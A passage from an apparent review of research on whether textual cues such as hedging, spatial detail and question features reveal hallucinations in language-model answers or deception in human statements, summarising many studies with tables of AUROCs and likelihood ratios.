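A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a feature of wording requires evidence, and the simplest way to look for one is to ask a model that lacks the evidence. If a language model without weather data writes "southwesterly winds at 12 km/h", exact wind speeds in a forecast don't prove that a model consulted such data. Likewise, GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray shows that professional radiology wording doesn't prove that a model saw an image. A radiology model that takes only text can serve as a more systematic baseline.

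Finding a feature in answers written with data isn't enough to show that the feature is uninformative. If exact wind speeds appear in 97% of forecasts written with data and 95% of those written without, their presence is almost no evidence that a forecast was written with data. If the second figure is 10%, the likelihood ratio is nearly 10, and their presence is strong evidence, though not proof. Researchers therefore have to count the feature in both groups, using the same questions and instructions.

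If the uninformed model fails to reproduce the feature, the feature may depend on evidence. But a more capable uninformed model, or one given a few examples of the style, might reproduce it. The failure is therefore more convincing when more effort went into producing an imitation.

Researchers can also withhold the evidence from the detector instead of the writer, as Volodichev and colleagues did when they trained an answer-only classifier. HaluBench labels indicate whether a source supports an answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.842 without the source, so a detector can do well on the unfiltered dataset without checking support.

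### When the question gives the error away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, withheld the answer as well. They gave questions to sBERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether a different model, Llama-3-8B, would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations either, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

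A classifier can predict errors from the question alone because questions contain clues about how likely an error is. The topic helps, since Llama may be good at science and bad at history. The format helps too, since anyone can guess a yes/no question correctly half the time. Other clues come from faulty answer keys. Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but one key lists only physics, so a model that names another is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

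The most revealing results are for ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts.

| AUROC on ParaRel | Training and test topics overlap | Topics do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.888, but the question alone gave 0.826. When Seo and colleagues separated the topics, the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, although both scores fell. The probe did detect something about Llama's knowledge, but its high original score mostly reflected something else. The difference between the scores is only a rough measure of what the probe adds, because the question and the activations contain overlapping information.

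In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a question are associated with errors in a model's answers. They took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and had a language model label each one for 17 features, such as negation or rare words. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. They counted a question as risky if at least four of the six answers were hallucinations.

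Vague questions had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, and questions with complex clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Answerable questions had a third of the odds. The correlations with risk were modest, at 0.27 for vagueness and 0.16 for complex clauses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for negation was 0.03, which was still highly statistically significant because almost any correlation would be with 369,837 questions.

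Question length is another case where pooling can mislead. Over all the data, longer questions were less risky, with a correlation of −0.27, but among questions that called for a free-form answer, risk rose sharply with length. The pooled correlation is probably negative because many of the longer questions came in formats where errors are rare, such as finding the answer in a supplied passage.

The results of Watson and colleagues suggest how a misleading cue could arise, although they did not examine the wording of the answers. If vague questions lead to both more errors and more hedged answers, hedges will predict errors in a pooled dataset, as the cue did in the tax and geography example. A company could still use hedges to choose which conversations to check, but a classifier given only the questions might work as well.

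### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two answers kept alike in everything except the property under test. In a study of errors, one answer is true and the other false, and both respond to the same question at about the same length. If a cue is still more common in the false answers, neither the question nor the length can explain it. If a difference found in unmatched answers disappears, variation in question or length was probably producing it.

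A cue that disappears under matching may still be useful. Hallucinated answers in RAGTruth QA are longer, and matching for length would discard that information. Matching helps researchers explain why a cue works, but they need answers in their natural proportions to measure how well it works in practice.

For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) built 212 matched pairs of true and false answers on subjects including programming, finance and medicine. The true answers came from authoritative sources, and a non-expert wrote the false ones from memory. The lengths within each pair differed by no more than 20%. Marín then used sentence encoders, programs that represent a text's content as a point in space, to count how often the true answer lay closer to the question than the false one did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

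| False answers | Share of pairs in which the true answer was closer (range over four encoders) |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% |
| Written by a person from memory | 69–78% |
| Written by a language model for the same 212 questions | 73–76% |

Marín attributes the high HaluEval figures to traces left in a text when its writer is instructed to write something false. The bottom row counts against that explanation, because the language model had the same kind of instruction and its errors were about as hard to spot as the person's. A more likely cause is the large difference in length that Volodichev and colleagues found in HaluEval.

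The human-written pairs also show what kind of error such a method can catch. When asked what the database command GROUP BY does, the non-expert described splitting a query among several machines, which is wrong but has the structure and vocabulary of a correct answer. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in words from a different part of biology. The true answer was closer in 56.9% of pairs where answers follow a fixed template, as with database commands, and in 87.8% of pairs explaining how the world works. The encoders were mostly detecting out-of-place vocabulary, and they usually missed false answers that used the right vocabulary.

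All the human errors came from one English speaker, so errors that other people make, or that models make spontaneously, may look different. The test is also easier than a reader's task because it presents a true and a false answer side by side.

Matching true and false answers rarely removes every other difference between them. TruthfulQA pairs a true answer with a popular misconception for each of 817 questions, so topic can't distinguish them. Marín still trained a classifier that separated them with an AUROC of 0.731. The proposed explanation is that the true answers are longer and more hedged, while the false ones are short and flat. If that is right, the classifier learned how the people who built TruthfulQA write, which has little to do with how a chatbot writes when it is wrong. Rerunning the classifier on pairs with equal length and hedging would test this explanation.

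### When the subject changes

A detector that has learned the quirks of one dataset should do badly on another, so researchers train on one dataset and test on others. In one *PARALLAX* experiment, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. DRIFT did transfer well from HaluEval to HaluBench, scoring 0.73, but this isn't surprising because two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

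A hospital that labels several hundred of its own model's answers may get a useful detector for similar answers, but it can't assume the detector will work for a law firm or for its own billing questions. Some subjects are difficult even for detectors trained on them. For detectors trained and tested on the same subject, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports AUROCs ranging from 0.93 for one model on science to 0.54 for another on computer code.

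Information about the question seems to be one reason for the failures. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes detectors trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on biomedical ones. Probes that read the answer's activations lost much of their accuracy. Another method first removes the part of the answer's representation that lines up with the question. On the biomedical questions, it beat SAPLMA, the strongest ordinary probe, by 0.10 to 0.21 AUROC on each of four models.

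Different datasets may also contain different faults. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), one score computed from activations identified incoherent answers almost perfectly, but incoherence is a different problem from factual error. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the average direction in which activations move between correct and hallucinated answers, both within and between datasets. The cosine is 1 if two datasets share a direction and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. It never exceeded 0.154 between datasets, and was about seven times as high within a dataset as between datasets. The study takes this as a sign that the datasets contain different types of hallucination. But each dataset also has its own quirks of construction, which could produce the same pattern.

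## Hedging as a sign of error

Hedges can help a reader spot errors only if the model uses phrases like "I think" more often when its internal confidence is low, and its internal confidence is low more often when it is wrong. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree.

If either link is missing, hedges say nothing about errors. If both are merely imperfect, their weaknesses multiply. Suppose a model has low confidence in 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. It hedges 40% of its low-confidence answers and 10% of the others, and nothing else affects its hedging. The gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates of a hedge is then

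TPR − FPR = (0.70 − 0.20) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15

In an invented example, the model's confidence predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.75, while its hedges alone predict them with an AUROC of about 0.58. The links between hedging and confidence and between confidence and correctness each look reasonably strong, but together they make hedging a weak sign of error.

An unprompted hedge is one that the model writes without being asked. Hedges can also be requested, either by a user who asks how sure the model is or by an operator through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Evidence that requested hedges help identify errors doesn't show that ordinary chatbot answers contain useful hedges.

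### Five models and 142 questions

Much of the earlier research asked models to state their confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two studies from 2024 found that models seldom expressed uncertainty and were often overconfident. Sadi and colleagues instead studied unprompted hedges in five models whose weights anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

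The test used 142 factual questions on subjects such as trivia, geography and medicine, each in two versions with the same answer key. The clear version contained everything needed to answer. The underspecified version left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers this has to guess which chief the user means, so a hedge would be appropriate.

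The models answered 98.3% of the clear prompts. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the underspecified ones and answered the rest. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into three levels by their wording. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". "Qualified" answers, the middle level, either contained words such as "likely" or "generally" or were plain statements. "Assertive" answers contained words such as "definitely".

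Leaving out the requests for clarification and the refusals, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| **Not hedged** | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| **Total** | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so 75.3% of the errors carried no hedge. The likelihood ratio is 24.7/11.1, or about 2.2, which means a hedge more than doubles the odds of an error. This ratio is slightly higher than the 2 for the invented cue in the worked example, but the AUROC is lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.65, because only 17% of answers contain a hedge. The absence of a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 0.85, so it lowers the odds of an error by only about 15%.

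Knowing whether an answer contains a hedge removes about 0.02 of the 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether it is wrong. If a system withheld every hedged answer, it would answer 83% of the time, and its error rate would fall only from 44% to 40%. Hedges are more useful for deciding what to check first. An editor who checked 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers chosen at random.

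These models were wrong unusually often because half of the prompts lacked essential information. Suppose only 10% of a model's answers were wrong and its hedging rates stayed the same. Of 1,000 answers, about 25 of the 100 wrong ones would contain a hedge, and so would about 100 of the 900 right ones. The precision of a hedge would be 25/125, or 20%. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would discard four right answers for each wrong one, and 8.6% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

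### How solid the difference is

Sadi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 3.93. If there were no link between hedges and errors, a difference at least this large would arise about twice in 10,000 times.

The statistical model accounted for hedges being more common on some questions and in some language models. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 2.6, close to the adjusted figure. Hedges therefore carry a little information about errors themselves, unlike the cue in the tax and geography example, which only identified the harder topic.

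In answers to the clear versions of the questions, hedges appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. In answers to the underspecified versions, they appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers and 16.4% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. Hedges may therefore be least useful as a sign of error when the model has to guess what the question means, although each ratio is based on fewer than 40 hedged right answers. The model noted the missing context or stated its assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers to underspecified questions.

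The study also nearly repeated a mistake in how researchers define errors, because the raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, including replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Sadi and colleagues then used an AI assistant to help review 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language, and reclassified 247 as abstentions. If they had counted all 247 as hedged errors, hedges would have appeared in about 49% of errors instead of 24.7%, and the likelihood ratio would have doubled to 4.4.

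The coding of hedges is a weaker part of the study. The raters' agreement was at first only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 answers that both had coded for wording. Such a jump suggests that they had settled on a mechanical rule. That makes the coding consistent, but the rule can still be a poor one, as it was for the clarification requests.

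The rule also does not treat "likely" as a hedge, although many readers would take it as a warning. Under a broader definition, more of the errors would count as hedged, but probably more of the right answers would too, so the effect on the AUROC is hard to predict.

Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its errors, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. Sadi and colleagues don't report how often the models hedged correct answers, so Gemma's hedges may be a better sign of error, or Gemma may just hedge more often overall.

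The setup also limits the results. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges. Three of the models can reason at length before they answer, but Sadi and colleagues used the lowest available setting, and they turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models. They tested no proprietary models. Fourteen questions also referred to answer options that the models weren't given. The results are good evidence about short factual answers produced with little or no reasoning, but weaker evidence about long explanations or answers produced after reasoning at length.

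### Hedges in other kinds of text

Results from other settings range from no signal to a modest one. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested models on the physics of magnetic resonance imaging and the operation of scanners. Across 5,460 free-text responses from four models, hedging predicted errors no better than chance in every model (AUROC about 0.50), so it would not help a technician spot wrong answers. The models may have hedged right and wrong answers equally often, or they may have almost never hedged.

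Hedges seem to be more informative in a model's written reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models' explanations of how they classified classroom talk. Explanations of wrong classifications contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "possibly", and more phrases such as "I think". The difference in tentative words was statistically significant, but that doesn't show how well those words identify individual errors. Many chatbots show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so they may never see these hedges.

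Text can also contain signs of error unrelated to hedging. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that uses a response's text to estimate the chance that it is correct. The program's AUROC was 0.8633 on the original responses and 0.8642 after the researchers removed the hedge words. Inserting hedges reduced the estimated chance by an average of 5.6 percentage points but lowered the AUROC only to 0.8573. The program therefore treats hedges as a mild sign of error, but it performs just as well without them.

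Some of that performance comes from recognizing hard questions. When the researchers compared only right and wrong responses to the same question, the AUROC fell to 0.726, which is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The program may also use knowledge of the subject, so its score doesn't measure what a person could learn from style alone.

### Whether models can choose the right word

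One possible reason for the weak signal is that models don't know which word goes with which probability. To test this, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models prompts that each contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was, judging by how tightly the numbers clustered.

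The calibration score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when a model used stronger words for larger quantities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's words also matched experts' numerical definitions to within about 8 percentage points on average.

No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Giving the models the summary statistics directly didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in turning the numbers into words.

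The certainty scores are probably too harsh. They penalized models for leaving phrases unused, but even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model had no good reason to call any of them "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored certainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The likelihood result is more informative about hedging because it shows that at least one strong model can match words to probabilities when it is given the probabilities. A lack of vocabulary therefore can't explain every uninformative hedge. It is unclear whether models choose words equally well when describing the probability that their own answer is right.

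### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

People interpret "likely" differently, so a model might use the word in an unusual but consistent way that a reader could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency. Their system prompt told the models to express uncertainty, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence, so the results apply to hedges the models were asked to use.

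Liu and Cohan define the *marker internal confidence* of a word as the average confidence of the sentences in which a model uses it:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

Here E is the word or phrase, S is the number of sentences containing it, and the sum runs over those sentences. They calculate the value separately for each model and dataset. To estimate conf(s), they sample 20 more answers to the same question and have another model judge whether each one contradicts sentence s. The confidence is 1 minus the share of answers that contradict it, with unclear cases counting as half a contradiction. If 5 of the 20 answers contradict the sentence and the rest support it, its confidence is 0.75. Sentences without a hedge are given their own special marker.

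They then use seven measures of how stable and meaningful these values are.

| Measure | What it compares | Range over the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a dataset | A word's average confidence and the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Error across datasets | A word's average confidence and the confidence of sentences from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
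| Variation of a word | How much a word's value changes between datasets, relative to its mean | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread between words | How far apart the values of different words are within a dataset, relative to their mean | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | The order of the words in one dataset and in another | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | A word's value and the model's accuracy, across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
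| Correlation with faithfulness | A word's value and how well the model's wording, as people read it, fits its confidence, across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

A word's value as a sign of error holds up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset but less well on other datasets. The changes can be large, as the results for Qwen3-32B show. SimpleQA consists of short, difficult factual questions, the HaluEval questions used here are about whether a response contains a hallucination, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

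| Marker internal confidence | SimpleQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The confidence that a hedge indicates depends on the dataset. "Likely" corresponds to a confidence of 0.57 on SimpleQA and 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. "Possibly" on SciQ indicates more confidence than "probably" on SimpleQA, and within SimpleQA, "might" ranks slightly above "probably". Part of the difference between datasets may come from the format, since SciQ has the model choose from four options, which makes repeated answers more likely to agree. Either way, a reader can't tell from the word alone how confident the model is.

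The high rank correlations suggest that models use words in a stable order, though much of that order is only the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama-3.3-70B. For most of the models, whether a sentence is hedged is therefore more useful to a reader than which hedge it contains.

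Liu and Cohan also found that words with lower values were generally more common in wrong answers. For several models, the correlation between a word's value and accuracy across datasets was above 0.6. The words therefore partly reflect how hard a dataset is, which a reader who knows the subject may be able to judge without them.

### What stated confidence adds

Statements of confidence that a model is asked to give, or that follow a set format, can be better signs of error than the hedges in ordinary answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined a system that handles conflicts between sources and separately presents a claim drawn from the model's own knowledge, marked "as far as I know". The accuracy of that claim depended strongly on the words that accompanied it.

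| Wording of the claim | Qwen: number of claims | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: number of claims | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

With the claims ranked in this order, the counts give an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. Both are better than the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found, though the tasks and models differ.

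For Qwen, most of the benefit comes from expressions of confidence. Hedges appear in only 8% of its claims, and using them alone gives an AUROC of about 0.55. Claims with explicit confidence are the most accurate, so the common advice to distrust a confident tone would be harmful here. But 67% of Qwen's claims contain neither a hedge nor an expression of confidence, and these are right 58.7% of the time, close to its overall accuracy of 62%.

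### Hedges on correct answers

A hedge on a correct answer counts as a false alarm in a test of error detection, but it may still reflect low confidence. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Who Flips?*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Initial answers that the models later abandoned contained more hedges than those they kept, a statistically significant difference.

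Unprompted hedges therefore seem to be somewhat related to how firmly a model holds to an answer, but pooling models and subjects may account for part of the result. Under the study's basic challenge, the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. The average by subject ranged from 20.9% for elementary mathematics to 80.8% for moral disputes. Moral questions probably attract more hedges than arithmetic does, whatever the model's confidence. The comparison would be more convincing if it held within each model and subject.

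### Errors without expressed doubt

Even wording that perfectly reflects a model's confidence can't reveal an error if that confidence is misplaced. Kim and colleagues divide confident errors into two types by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. A *semantic illusion* is a wrong answer that the model gets right under at least one of these variations. A *confabulation* stays wrong under all of them, and the model never expresses doubt.

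Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to test 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the methods compute a suspicion score from a measure of uncertainty. The table shows the average results for these seven when the labels came from answer-only instructions, and after the researchers added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know".

| | Openly uncertain answers | Confabulations | Semantic illusions |
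|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean suspicion score, answer-only instructions** | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| **Mean suspicion score, "I don't know" allowed** | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **Share missed, answer-only instructions** | 22.9% | 34.2% | 35.6% |
| **Share missed, "I don't know" allowed** | 30.8% | 50.4% | 35.9% |

The detectors gave the highest scores to answers that already expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore look successful on a test with many such answers, even if it misses many confident errors. The methods varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points in the miss rate for confabulations when "I don't know" was allowed. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular detector.

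With the added instruction, confabulations also fell from 36% of errors to 4%, while openly uncertain answers rose from 2% to 32%. On many questions where the models had seemed persistently confident, they admitted ignorance once they were told they could. The figures exaggerate the benefit for a user who asks once, because a single unsure reply among all the variants moves a question out of the confabulation category. They still suggest that the instructions strongly affect how much doubt a reader sees.

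Methods that look for verbal uncertainty were best at finding openly uncertain answers and worst at finding confabulations. The definitions almost guarantee this, since a confabulation contains no expressed doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that compare the meaning of repeated answers were best at correcting semantic illusions, which change when someone asks the question differently.

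Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's activations were the best at detecting confabulations. This suggests that the activations can contain signs of an error that are missing from the model's words. But the groups of methods were small. Only two methods used verbal uncertainty, and one of them also used activations. A reader who has only a single finished answer can use only the verbal signal, which is the least suited to detecting confabulations.

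### Caution that marks no particular doubt

Some cautious phrases don't weaken any specific claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy" and contrasts it with genuine markers of uncertainty. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy" limits a particular claim and names the evidence for it. Saying that a subject is "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" does neither. "It depends on how one defines causation" is also empty unless the writer says which definition leads to which conclusion.

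Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Performed hesitancy appeared about 0.114 times per sentence in the models' essays, compared with 0.057 for the experts and 0.058 for the other writers. Genuine markers appeared 0.242 times per sentence in the models' essays, between the experts' 0.283 and the other writers' 0.182.

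The prompts may explain some of the difference. They told the models, but not the human writers, to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this encouraged genuine markers and may have reduced the empty ones, but a model could also respond with stock phrases. A language model can do the labeling in this method, and Bakhshi did not formally check the labels against human judgments. The study also didn't test whether the essays were correct, so it can't show that performed hesitancy is unrelated to errors.

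If stock caution is unrelated to whether an answer is right, it would make hedging, an already weak sign of error, less informative. If the models that Sadi and colleagues tested had added a stock cautious phrase to a random 20% of all their answers, a reader who treated every such phrase as a hedge would have found one in 40% of wrong answers and 29% of right ones. The likelihood ratio would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.4. Readers can avoid some of this loss by ignoring caution that applies to the whole subject and looking for hedges attached to a claim that could be false.

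## Spatial and sensory detail as a sign of real observation

The idea that rich detail is a sign of real observation has a basis in research on human memory. Psychologists have tested it on liars and truth-tellers for decades, and the average effect of spatial detail is small and varies greatly between studies. Applying the idea to language models requires further assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

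### From memory research to lie detection

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories of real events differ in content from memories of imagined ones. People perceive a real event through their senses, at a particular place and time, so the memory should contain sensory, spatial and temporal detail. An imagined event comes from thinking, so the memory should contain more traces of reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on" (summarized in Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022, *Verbal Lie Detection*). Telling the two kinds of memory apart is called *reality monitoring*.

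The original theory was about how people judge their own memories. In the early 1990s, researchers began applying it to other people's statements, assuming that a truth-teller recalls a real event and a liar recalls an imagined one. Trained coders read each statement and score how much detail of each kind it contains. Spatial details include where the event happened and where people and objects were in relation to each other.

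Most lies alter only part of a true story, so the assumption about liars is often wrong. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which truth-tellers and liars carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewers asked only what the participants had done, so nobody needed to invent anything, yet the liars still gave fewer details. Many liars try to keep their stories simple, and this caution can leave an account short of detail even when the memory is real.

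### The size of the effect in people

Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, combined 40 studies that compared accounts of real and invented events. They measured each difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, d converts to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC above 0.5 means real accounts tend to contain more of the feature.

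| Feature | d | AUROC | Expected range of 80% of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal detail | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.03 to 1.10 |
| Sensory detail | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.46 to 1.25 |
| Spatial detail | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.59 to 1.15 |
| Traces of reasoning | −0.11 | 0.47 | −0.93 to 0.70 |
| Total score | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.93 |

Spatial detail separates real from invented accounts less well than sensory or temporal detail does. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real accounts for having too little spatial detail would catch only about 15% of invented ones.

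The range in the last column includes a correction for disagreement between coders. For spatial detail, it covers large effects in both directions. If the true effects follow a bell curve, invented accounts contain more spatial detail than real ones in about a third of settings. An investigator who didn't know which kind of setting they were dealing with could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the amount of spatial detail.

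The average effect for sensory detail is estimated at 0.36, but the published 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Counting words instead of details

Coding by hand is slow, so many researchers use word-counting software such as LIWC. *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012) combined 13 studies that used LIWC. It reports that liars used more space-related words than truth-tellers, the opposite of what reality monitoring predicts, but gives no figure for the difference. It found no significant difference in sensory words, but their later analysis of 44 studies, *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (2015), found that liars used fewer sensory and perceptual words.

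Human coders and software can also give different results for the same statements. In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, a study of lies about people's intentions, human coders found more spatial details in the deceptive statements. The software counts did not support the prediction that truthful statements would contain more. The study suggests that liars may overcompensate, and it cites earlier work in which people who lied about their weekend plans mentioned more people and places. Nobody has perceived a future event, so lies about plans are a poor test of reality monitoring. But they do show that people can give plenty of spatial detail without having observed anything.

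Single cues are generally weak. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports that single cues counted by dictionary software were about 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The 3,653 classifiers that combined many cues did much better, with an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Large language models used as classifiers did no better than simple statistical models.

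Even the 74.4% may be too optimistic for practical use. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Classifiers tested on a different dataset also scored about 5 percentage points lower than those tested within a single dataset.

### Arguments that the writer does not believe

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that earlier classifiers had succeeded largely because of how researchers built the datasets. They collected 2,803 short persuasive texts and labeled a text deceptive if the writer argued for something they did not believe, whether or not it was true. A writer who believes that camels store water in their humps is therefore sincere when arguing for that false claim, and deceptive when arguing, correctly, that the humps store fat.

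For the first set of 1,031 German texts, participants argued for a statement and then reported whether they believed it. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so participants in the other two sets (968 German texts and 804 English ones) committed to a belief before writing. Each then wrote one text supporting that belief and one supporting its opposite. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

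Velutharambath and colleagues drew their cues from a list of expected signs of lying, which includes less spatial and temporal detail, fewer sensory words and more hedging. None of the cues they tested correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree in any of the three sets.

Classifiers also failed to separate truthful from deceptive texts. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, the F-measure averaged over the two classes, on which guessing scores about 0.5 out of 1. On the two newer sets, classifiers trained on linguistic cues and a fine-tuned language model both scored close to that level. Large language models reached 0.53 to 0.57 with the best instructions, apart from one score of 0.73 that came mostly from labeling everything deceptive.

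The same kinds of trained classifier scored 0.7 to 0.8 on DecOp, an older dataset in which people argued for and against their own views on issues such as abortion and euthanasia. But the cues that worked on one older dataset often failed or reversed on another. For example, a LIWC score for "authentic" language was higher in truthful opinions but lower in truthful personal narratives than in deceptive ones. This is strong evidence that no one set of words signals lying in every context.

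A dataset's construction can produce such cues. Some researchers took truthful hotel or product reviews from real customers and asked other people to write the deceptive ones, so a classifier could learn to tell customers from study participants. In opinion datasets, the position argued could predict the label. If most participants favor the permissive side on several issues, most arguments for restriction will be lies, and a classifier can score well by recognizing restrictive language.

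Velutharambath and colleagues didn't remove these differences from the older datasets and retest the classifiers, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The classifiers' success on DecOp also carried over to topics they had not seen in training, which rules out simple memorization of topics. Some of the signal may come from how people argue against their own moral convictions.

The null result for individual cues is also weaker evidence than it appears. Gancedo and colleagues found an average spatial effect of d = 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. A study with 804 texts and a correction for testing 100 cues would detect a correlation that small only about half the time. The classifiers' near-chance performance is better evidence that these texts contain no practically useful signal.

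The type of text matters too. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, which defends verbal cues, points out that researchers have studied them mainly in accounts of events from people's own lives. These arguments were about facts such as what is inside a camel's hump, which few participants have observed. The failure of spatial detail on these arguments is therefore weak evidence about whether it helps to identify real eyewitness accounts. The failure is more relevant to chatbots, which often explain facts that nobody in the conversation has observed.

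### How a language model rewrites an invented story

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a language model change a story to make it seem real or invented. The stories came from a collection in which some participants recalled events from their lives and others made up stories from short summaries of those events. A classifier trained on the collection separated real stories from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

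Human participants and the model Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories to fool this classifier without changing their meaning. They had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label after each one. The researchers also calculated a reality-monitoring score, which rises when a text contains more perceptual language or fewer words about thinking.

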